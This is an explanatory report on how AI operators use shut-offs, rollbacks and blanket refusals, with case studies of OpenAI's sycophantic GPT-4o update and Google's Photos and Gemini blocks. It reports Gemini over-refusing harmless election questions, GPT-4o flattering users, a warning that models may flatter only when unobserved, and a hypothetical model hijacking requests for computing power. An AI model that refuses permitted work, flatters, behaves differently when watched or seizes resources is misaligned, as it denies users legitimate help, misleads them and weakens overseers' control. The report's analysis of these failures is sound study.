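# Emergency shut-offs, rollbacks and blanket refusals in deployed AI, and what they cost

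## What coarse emergency measures are and how over-blocking is measured

AI systems sometimes misbehave after release, when the public or other companies already depend on them. A chatbot may give dangerous instructions, an image tool may produce output that insults the people shown, or a new version may perform worse than the one it replaced. The operator (the company that runs the system and controls access to it) can respond by switching off a feature, making the system refuse a whole topic, withdrawing the model or restoring an older version. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, YouTube and Meta took emergency steps broadly like these between 2015 and 2026.

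Operators often choose a response within hours. By then, users' posts or complaints have made the harm clear, but the cause could still be the latest update, a new trick for getting past the safeguards, or an outside attack. Operators can leave the system running while engineers look for the fault, which lets the harm continue, or they can stop a large part of the system at once, which also blocks a great deal of harmless use.

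A coarse measure is an emergency restriction that stops a whole feature, topic, model, release or user group, including harmless use. A targeted fix removes or blocks the specific fault and leaves other use alone. These are the ends of a scale. Suppose a chatbot has begun to explain how to make a particular poison. The operator could train it to refuse that recipe, or have it refuse every question about poisons, which would turn away toxicologists and worried parents. The operator could also have it refuse all chemistry questions, or shut it down. With each broader measure, the operator needs to know less about what went wrong, but more harmless use is stopped. This loss of harmless use is usually called over-blocking.

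### Five classes of correction

In *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sorted the steps an operator can take after releasing a model into five classes. They were mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, but they accept that companies may want to use the same tools against lesser harms.

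| Class | What the operator limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Who may use the system | Blocking accounts or internet addresses linked to misuse |
| Access frequency limits | How much people may use it | A cap on prompts per hour |
| Capability or feature restrictions | What the system can do | Filtering out text that looks like malware or a viral genome |
| Use case restrictions | What people may use it for | A ban on uses where a failure could do serious harm, such as self-driving cars |
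| Shutdown | Whether the system is available at all | Withdrawing the model from the market, or cutting power to its servers |

A measure's class does not determine how much harmless use it stops. User-based restrictions, for example, range from blocking one abusive account, which is close to a targeted fix, to blocking a whole country, which is very coarse. Rollback, replacing a faulty release with an earlier version believed to be sound, has no row of its own. O'Brien and colleagues treat the earlier model mainly as a substitute for customers to use while the current one is out of service.

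Operators can combine the classes. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts. Startups use the higher limit to build agents, programs that carry out long tasks by prompting the model repeatedly, and someone uses such agents against the government of a small country. The company brings back a cap for everyone except approved users on an allowlist, such as emergency services and energy firms. The cap stays in place for several months while the company identifies the culprits, and during that time the startups lose the higher limit even though they did nothing wrong.

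Shutting down a model does the most harm to the users who depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break products that other businesses have built on the model, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it generated false information. Neither was available long enough for many people to rely on it. A company whose model is built into thousands of other products will find withdrawal much harder, and it may also fear losing customers to a less careful competitor.

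O'Brien and colleagues advise preparing for this before anything goes wrong. With AI products, a fallback usually means sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. They use the word for any backup, including ordinary software and human staff, and want contracts to require one wherever an interruption could be dangerous. They also recommend that operators keep an allowlist ready, warn safety-critical customers first and reserve the right to restrict the model in their terms of service. A backup will not always fit, however. For example, a product that feeds long documents into a model will break if the substitute accepts only short ones.

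In another of their scenarios, a company shuts down a model without knowing the cause of the problem. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of the model's answers become unrelated to the questions, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%. An automatic limit, set at 3% unsatisfactory answers, cuts off everyone except customers on a small allowlist, who continue to get unrelated answers. By 5 a.m. the security team has noticed that these answers all concern biology, and suspects a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the team shuts the model down without asking. The engineers later discover that the model itself had been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power.

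The company in the story then decides not to replace the model with an older one, because older models might have the same tendency. The case is made up, and the drastic choice proves right in it, which may not be true of real incidents. But in general, a rollback helps only if the fault appeared after the version the operator goes back to, and the operator can only guess whether it did until the cause is known.

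All five classes also depend on the company still controlling access to the model. Once its weights (the numbers that make it up) are public, anyone with a copy can keep running it.

### Restoring a safe state first

When a large online service has a major outage, its engineers' first job is to get it into a safe state. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping such services running), tells them to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause first: "Stopping the bleeding should be your first priority." They can send traffic to machines that still work, turn requests away or disable parts of the system.

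Google compares this to pilot training, which teaches that the first job in an emergency is to fly the airplane. If a bug is corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the whole system may be better than letting it run. Engineers should still save logs and other evidence, which they will need to diagnose the problem.

Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, describes a generic mitigation as an action that helps in a wide variety of outages. Its most important property is that "You don't need to fully understand your outage to use it." Rollback is probably the most common. An engineer may also run the service in a reduced mode, block a user or query that is causing problems, move traffic elsewhere, or isolate the faulty part so that it stops breaking the rest.

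The argument for such tools is that they can stop damage before anyone has found its cause. Users suffer until the damage stops, and a team whose only tools are specific to one problem has to let the damage continue while it investigates. Investigations are hard to speed up, so Mace proposes judging a team by its time to mitigate instead of its time to fix. Rollback in particular often works before anyone has confirmed the cause because, in Google's experience, a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it, such as a new configuration or a change in the kind of traffic. The latest change is therefore a likely cause, and undoing it is a reasonable bet.

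Still, the operator needs some idea of what kind of failure it faces. Mace gives the example of a team that moves traffic away from a machine because a new release has caused errors there, and sees the same errors half an hour later when the next machine receives the release. Preparation also matters, because in Mace's view far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback and find out during an outage that they do not.

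A badly chosen measure can make things worse. In *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recall a fifteen-minute global outage at YouTube in 2016. Engineers tried to relieve the system by shedding load, which set off a cascade of further failures. They conclude that a mitigation's risk should match the severity of the outage, and that an emergency is a bad time to try one for the first time. They also want every service to have a "big red button", a simple action planned in advance that reverses a risky change or shuts down whatever it started.

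The rule applies only partly to AI. In an ordinary outage the service is already failing its users, so a crude repair does them little further harm. A misbehaving chatbot usually still works well for nearly everyone, so an operator who switches it off causes an outage. Rolling back to a sound version largely avoids this problem because users still have a useful service. The closest parallel to a shutdown in Google's chapter is the frozen system with the corrupted data, where engineers give up a working service to prevent something worse.

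Speed matters for AI all the same. O'Brien and colleagues point to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They suggest learning from automatic brakes in other industries, among them the shutdown systems of nuclear plants and the circuit breakers of financial markets, which halt trading when prices move too far. ("Circuit breakers" is also the name of an unrelated technique for training AI models.)

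### Counting the harmless requests

Measuring over-blocking requires counting a safeguard's false positives, the harmless requests or items it treats as harmful. Two ratios use this count, and people easily confuse them.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful, screens the requests first. If it catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

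False positive rate = 9,999 ÷ 999,900 = 1%

Precision = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

Only about one in a hundred blocked requests was harmful, even though the classifier was right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests. This happens because harmful requests are rare. Catching all of them would raise precision only to 0.99%. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. An operator who reports a 1% false positive rate and a critic who complains that 99% of the blocked requests were harmless may well be describing the same filter.

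The same arithmetic applies to coarse measures. Suppose all 100 harmful requests concern one topic, which accounts for 10,000 requests in total.

| Measure | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 0.98% |
| Refusing the whole topic | 100 | 9,900 | 0.99% | 1% |
| Shutdown | 100 | 999,900 | 100% | 0.01% |

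In this example, refusing the topic scores slightly better than the classifier on every measure, but it may be far worse for people who work on that topic. It blocks 100% of their harmless requests, whereas a classifier whose mistakes fell evenly would block one in a hundred. An overall rate doesn't show this difference, so it helps to also calculate the rate for the affected group.

Shutdown stops one more harmful request than the classifier does, and 989,901 more harmless ones. That might be justified if the one harmful request could lead to mass deaths, but it would be absurd if the request would only produce a rude poem. Neither ratio measures severity, so a rule for choosing between measures has to account for it separately. An operator may also over-block on purpose by setting a safety margin, so that the classifier blocks some probably harmless requests in order to let fewer harmful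 ones through. Anthropic did this in mid-2026, when its model Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions.

In practice, the numbers are harder to get than the example suggests. To calculate precision, someone has to review blocked requests and decide which were harmful, and reviewers will disagree about dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. When the operator has switched off a feature, there may be nothing to review because people stop sending requests, so the operator has to estimate the lost use from earlier traffic.

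Rarity also causes problems for the alarms that trigger emergency measures. O'Brien and colleagues warn that too many false alarms will lead staff to assume the next one is also false, and that an automatic trigger set too low will withdraw a model for no reason. They suggest a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. They add that setting a threshold too high could be catastrophic, because the company might fail to act on a real danger.

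### How often operators restrict a system

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how common these measures are. The team gathered 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, including 7,027 from the largest, which is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entries are news reports, and more than one can concern the same incident. The team used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the actions anyone took in response from each article. It found none in 2,803 entries, and a formatting fault removed nine more, leaving 6,893.

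GPT-5-mini then gave each remaining entry up to five labels from the AI Risk Response Taxonomy, a list of 32 types of response. Researchers at MIT had already defined 23 of these from published frameworks, and Popchanovska and colleagues added nine to cover what they found in the articles. Two of the nine are "System and feature restrictions", for cases where a company disables a capability or withdraws a model, and "Usage and access limitations", for cases such as a pause in one country or industry.

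Of the reports that mention any response, 19.5% to 25.2% mention a restriction (at least one of those two labels), depending on the collection. Investigations appear in 30.1% to 42.8%, and action by courts, police or regulators in 33.5% to 44.6%.

These shares are rough. The model saw only the names of the labels, without definitions. Two people labelled a sample of 300 entries under the same conditions. At least one chose "system and feature restrictions" for 59 entries, but both chose it for only 36. Some individual labels look wrong. An entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer counts as a restriction because the article also mentions that Apple had suspended a news summary tool. Entries about the technology site CNET do not count, even though its owner paused its AI-written articles.

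The restriction label also does not correspond to coarse measures. Popchanovska and colleagues apply it to OpenAI's decision to change how ChatGPT answers personal questions and to add reminders to take breaks, which is closer to a targeted fix. Newspapers report lawsuits far more readily than quiet engineering work, so many targeted fixes probably never reached the collections. We therefore cannot tell from the study how often operators choose a coarse measure over a narrow one.

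Despite its title, the paper does not show whether the measures worked. Popchanovska and colleagues state that their taxonomy describes the responses found in the public record, and that a report of a restriction does not establish that harm fell or that the problem did not return. They leave it to future work to link each response to what followed, such as whether similar incidents recurred and how long the harm lasted. Their labels also do not record how much harmless use a restriction stopped.

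## OpenAI's rollback of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025. OpenAI restored the earlier version before it fully understood the fault, much as Google tells its engineers to restore a safe state first.

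### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company promised better problem-solving in science and maths, better timing in saving memories (facts about the user that ChatGPT carries into later chats) and subtle changes to how the model responded.

Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The chatbot also gave dangerous reassurance to people who said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. The usual name for this fault is sycophancy, a model's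 tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI also counted encouraging anger, self-doubt and impulsive decisions as sycophancy.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before each conversation. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared leaked copies of the two versions. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The company later said that the old wording had not caused the flattery and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

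OpenAI began the rollback on Monday 28 April and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and would "hopefully" reach paying users later that day (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). By 2 May all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT was going to the earlier version.

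### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI makes an update of this kind by training an existing model further. Engineers first train it on good example answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

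The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

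Before release, OpenAI ran the new model through fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also ran safety tests, which mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user. Experienced staff chatted with the model to judge how it felt to use. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

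The test questions and the A/B test gave good results, but neither measured sycophancy. Like the training, the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and on which answers users preferred, so a model trained to please people was likely to do well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the winning candidate, which staff called HH, also made users more likely to come back each day.

According to OpenAI, some of the staff who chatted with the model felt that it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the people best placed to notice the fault had warned OpenAI, which released the update because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI later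 called this decision "the wrong call". Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### Why there was no quick patch

Each training change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but such changes can still do harm together. As a made-up example, suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. The total score is the weighted average of the two signals, and two separate changes each move ten percentage points of weight from the main signal to the thumbs signal.

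| Weights (main / thumbs) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 80% / 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 | Frank |
| After one change: 70% / 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 | Frank |
| After both changes: 60% / 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |

Engineers who tested either change alone would find that the model was still frank. To find the cause afterwards, they would have to train and test versions with different combinations of changes, which takes far longer than restoring a stored model. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it had no established way to check whether a patch had fixed the problem.

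The new system prompt was the quickest narrow remedy. OpenAI reported that it mitigated much of the harm, but a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any tendency learned in training remains. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University, who thought that targeted measures might bring small improvements but that a full solution needed substantial changes to training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that training a model not to flatter might only teach it not to flatter when people would notice.

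According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's staff concluded on the Monday that the likely cause was training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. By then the company had already decided to roll back the update. Four days later, OpenAI was more cautious in its own account, where it called this explanation an early assessment and said that several changes "may have played a part".

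### What a rollback needs and what it discards

A rollback needs a stored earlier version, and OpenAI had one from late March, which its staff called GG. Outside developers, who reach OpenAI's models through its API (a connection for other companies' software), could not count on having the same choice. The API offered the March version only under a label that always pointed to the newest release. OpenAI planned to add a fixed copy, called a dated snapshot, within weeks. Wu (2026) found in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it had still not done so more than a year later.

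A restored model must also work with the rest of the current product, such as the system prompt, the memory feature and the apps. This was probably easy for the earlier version of GPT-4o, which had been running in the same product until a few days before, but the switch still took a day. An older model could need much more work.

Finally, the operator needs evidence that the old version is sound, and this was the weakest part of OpenAI's case. The company described GG, the version it restored, as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding, though doing so might have removed more of the flattery.

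Later figures suggest that the restored model still had a serious problem with sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in early tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less often than the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. GPT-4o therefore gave such answers three to four times as often. In the audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

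Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They do not sort these cases by model version, so the count does not show how many a rollback to an even earlier version would have prevented. It does show that the version before the latest one can be far from safe.

The rollback also removed HH's improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and maths, which had no obvious connection to flattery. OpenAI did not quantify this loss in either of its accounts.

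### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against release is a tester's judgement. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It also planned to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to let users choose among several personalities.

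There are some signs that OpenAI's practice changed. In June 2025 it rolled back an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after release. The update was meant to improve answer length, but automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. In April, the clearest warning had come from users. When OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer, it announced that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. A customer quoted the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum.

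### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. This was a product decision, not an emergency measure. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the company wanted to spare users from choosing among models. Users got no transition period, and their old chats continued on GPT-5 when reopened. Developers kept access through the API.

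After many complaints, Altman said the next day that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users, but not free users, had it back in their menu, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the protest on X. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a "huge blow". Others objected mainly to losing the choice. Mentions of users' rights were more common in posts that described a forced change, though Lai treats this only as an association. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what some users lost but not how many felt that way.

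In September 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could now send a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This measure was narrower, since GPT-4o still handled other conversations, but people campaigning to keep the model objected to it too.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates demand, because free users could not choose the model. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the API did not change at that point.

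About two weeks' notice was short, given Altman's promise. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else was an adequate substitute. Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In May 2026 OpenAI gave users more notice, 30 days before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days before retiring o3. GPT-4o is also due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026).

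### Why the rollback was cheap

| Event | Time from release to withdrawal | Notice | What users received instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback, April 2025 | About 4 days | None | The version they had used the week before |
| Removal, August 2025 | 451 days | None | GPT-5, which was new that day |
| Retirement, February 2026 | 641 days | About two weeks | Newer models, mainly GPT-5.2 |

OpenAI gave no notice before the April rollback or before it removed GPT-4o in August, but only the August removal set off a campaign to bring the old model back. The April rollback began three days after the update's release was complete, so users still remembered the old version and few could have built working habits or attachments around the new one. Software that used a dated snapshot had never switched to the update. By August, people had spent more than a year learning how GPT-4o behaved, and OpenAI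 replaced it with an unfamiliar model.

If OpenAI had left HH running for six months, rolling it back would have been more like the August removal. Many people would have grown fond of the flattering version, and some would have needed its better memory or maths. An operator that may have to undo a release therefore has good reason to look for faults in the first few days, when users would still lose little from a rollback.

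## Google's disabled features: the gorilla label, Gemini's pictures of people and election questions

OpenAI could restore a version of GPT-4o that its users had been using a few days before. Google seems to have had no sound earlier version to return to in any of the three cases below, so it disabled whatever had failed or seemed likely to fail. Each feature would stay off until Google decided to restore it, which took more than a month in the quickest case and had still not happened after eight years in the slowest.

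### The gorilla label in Google Photos

Google Photos, an app for storing and searching pictures, came out in May 2015. It labelled photos automatically, so a user could search for "dog" without sorting them first. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the app had labelled photos of him and a Black friend as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped using the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

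*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), a New York Times article, reports that two former employees blamed the training data, which they said included too few photos of Black people. They also said Google had asked too few of its staff to try the feature before release. Fixing the problem properly therefore meant gathering new data, retraining the software and testing it again, which was far harder than removing a word from the list of labels.

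Google Photos was still blocking the word "gorilla" years later. For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, WIRED (2018) tested the app on a collection of 40,000 images that included plenty of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned "no results" for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". It found capuchin and colobus monkeys only when the search left out the word "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking all four terms.

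The New York Times used only 44 images in 2023, but its reporters ran into a wider block.

| Search term | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

The block almost certainly grew from one word to most primates while image recognition was improving quickly. The two tests used different photos and might have disagreed by chance, but a Google spokesman told the newspaper that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape.

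Nobody seems to have measured how much this inconvenienced users. Searches for apes must be a tiny share of all searches, but Google has said that nearly half a billion people search in Photos each month. If one in 10,000 looked for an ape, nearly 50,000 people a month would find nothing. Some could get round the block by searching for the setting instead. When WIRED uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas, a few turned up under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo".

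Google had reason to fear a repeat of the Photos incident. Years later, according to a person familiar with the matter, its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and engineers rushed to fix it before release. In 2020 a Google labelling service tagged a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun", as AlgorithmWatch recalls in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

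Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, suspected in 2023 that Google's software could by then tell apes from people and that the company was mainly protecting its reputation. Google Lens, a tool that searches the web from a photo, provided some support for this. When reporters showed it a gorilla, it returned pictures of other gorillas but did not name the animal. Still, software that can match pictures of gorillas may also, very occasionally, mistake a person for a gorilla.

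It is unclear whether the block is still in place in 2026. The Museum of Failure, which exhibits failed products, says in *Google PHOTOS* that the block was still in place nearly a decade later, but describes no test. According to WTOP's *Why Google Photos search feels broken* (2026), Google has also rebuilt the app's search around newer AI, which most users can no longer turn off. The results from 2023 may therefore no longer hold.

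### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini in early February 2024 and stopped it from generating pictures of people later that month. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained why in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which makes sense when someone asks for football players or a person walking a dog. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as many historical scenes, and some of the results were inaccurate or offensive. Over time, the model also became "way more cautious than we intended", in Raghavan's words, and refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

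That second problem is over-blocking, and Google dealt with it by blocking every picture of a person. This choice makes some sense because the alternatives also had drawbacks. For a narrow patch, Google would have had to work out which prompts called for a varied group and which did not, for any period or culture a user might name. Removing the diversity tuning might have produced people of only one ethnicity. Making the model less cautious might have let through violent or sexual images, which Google had also tuned it to avoid. A rollback would have removed the whole image feature, since it was only three weeks old.

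Google paused only Gemini's pictures of people, so users could still ask for landscapes or animals. The feature was also so new that few users had probably come to depend on it, and newness similarly helped limit the disruption from OpenAI's rollback.

Raghavan promised significant improvement and "extensive testing" before the feature came back, but gave no date. It was still off more than five weeks later, when Quartz compared several chatbots' refusals. Google eventually brought pictures of people back. Shortly before the November 2024 US election, it reported that Gemini was making images with Imagen 3, which had replaced the Imagen 2 model behind the original feature. By then Google had also restricted election-related images.

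### Gemini's refusal of election questions

In December 2023, Google said in *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* that it would restrict which election questions Bard, as Gemini was then called, and its experimental AI feature in Search could answer. Its stated reason was "an abundance of caution on such an important topic".

Tests soon supported that caution. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects had election officials and other experts put voters' questions to five models, including Gemini, for *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024). The chatbots were prone to sending voters to nonexistent polling places, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*.

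TechCrunch reported that by March Google was extending the restriction to every country with an upcoming election. When users asked about a party, candidate or politician, Gemini replied "I'm still learning how to answer this question" and suggested Google Search. Google was also under political pressure in India, where a minister had accused it a few weeks earlier of breaking the country's IT rules after Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Google did not mention the episode when it announced the restriction in *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024).

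Many of the questions that Gemini refused were harmless:

- Tech Monitor asked how to register to vote in the UK.
- A news report collected by the AI Incident Database gives "who is Donald Trump" as another example.
- Gilbert (2024), in *Google's and Microsoft's AI Chatbots Refuse to Say Who Won*, found that Gemini would not confirm Joe Biden's victory in 2020 or give the result of any other election.
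- Gemini also refused to discuss the attempt to assassinate Trump in 2024, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

Google's explanation does not justify a block this broad. The company was worried about current candidates, voting procedures and results, where AI can make mistakes "as it learns or as news breaks". That is a good reason to stop a chatbot from reporting a live count, but not to withhold the result of an election held more than three years earlier. Google probably found it much easier to detect that a question was about politics than to judge whether the answer might have changed. Even so, TechCrunch got past the detection by misspelling its questions.

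AI Forensics' *Chatbots*, an audit of chatbots during the 2024 elections, found that Gemini blocked election prompts in ordinary wording with 98% consistency. The figure for Microsoft's Copilot was 50%, and its rate for questions about the EU elections fell from 90% in English to 28% in German. ChatGPT's website had no extra election safeguard. But Google had not applied the block to Gemini's API, so other companies' apps built on the model could still give voters wrong answers.

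Chatbots that answered election questions instead of refusing sometimes got them wrong. For *Don't bother asking AI about the EU elections*, CORRECTIV (2024) asked three chatbots twelve questions about politics, climate change and Covid-19. Gemini refused to answer the simplest ones, Copilot mixed up the leading candidates, and ChatGPT recommended Telegram channels that did not exist. A voter whom Gemini sent to Google Search was probably better off than one who believed either of the other chatbots. The link to Search was the kind of backup O'Brien and colleagues recommend, and it made the refusals much less harmful.

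### From refusing a topic to refusing advice

The restriction outlasted the election it was meant for. In January 2025 Gemini would not answer a question about what people attending Trump's inauguration should be concerned about, according to NewsBusters' *Google AI Undermines Trump's Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance*. NewsBusters is a partisan site that accuses Google of bias, but the refusal it quotes has the same wording as the one Fox reported the previous summer.

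By June 2026 Google had lifted the general block on Gemini. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, ran a quick test and found that Gemini and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, now answered election questions. Ordinary Search still left out AI answers about elections. The block on Gemini had therefore lasted between ten months and a little over two years.

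Google had also found better sources for the answers. It announced in *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results* that the Associated Press would supply Gemini with a live news feed. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, September 2026) announced tools in Search and the Gemini app that would show polling places and registration deadlines from official data. These directly address the out-of-date answers Google had worried about in 2024.

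Gemini still refuses to tell people how to vote. Before the midterms, the US broadcaster NPR tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent. All five chatbots declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some of which said the user was "in a hurry", four of them gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, while Gemini refused throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). So Google had replaced its ban on election questions with a narrower ban on requests for voting recommendations, much as Anthropic later narrowed Claude Fable 5's block on biology questions.

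The narrower ban probably stops little harmless use. Anthropic told NPR that users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of a sample of US conversations with Claude. Gemini's users may differ, but the share would have to be many times higher to matter much.

It is harder to say whether Gemini's factual answers are now good enough. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that the error rate of Google's AI on voters' questions fell from 6.9% in late 2025 to zero in early 2026. But in a study described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, including Gemini, had at least one factual error. That figure is not for Gemini alone, and the study covered news more widely, where facts change faster and are more open to dispute than a registration deadline. In a third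 study, also described in Bot Mutiny, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated in October 2026. Three of the seven products tested were Google's, but Claude and Copilot made three-quarters of the clear errors. Lifting the block has probably exposed voters to some mistakes, though fewer than they would get from some of Gemini's competitors.

### Why temporary blocks persist

Google's stated reason for keeping apes out of Photos was that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, agreed. She asked how often anyone needs to label a gorilla, and set that against the harm of repeating a racist insult. Put as a rule, an operator should lift a block when

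value of the restored function > probability of a repeat × harm of a repeat

Photos is so large that the probability is very hard to bring down. Suppose the software mistook one photo of a person in a billion for an ape, and users stored 20 billion photos of people. Google could expect about 20 such labels, and one screenshot would be enough to cause a scandal. Testing could hardly rule this out, because to be 95% confident that the error is rarer than one in a billion, Google would have to check about three billion photos of people without finding a mistake.

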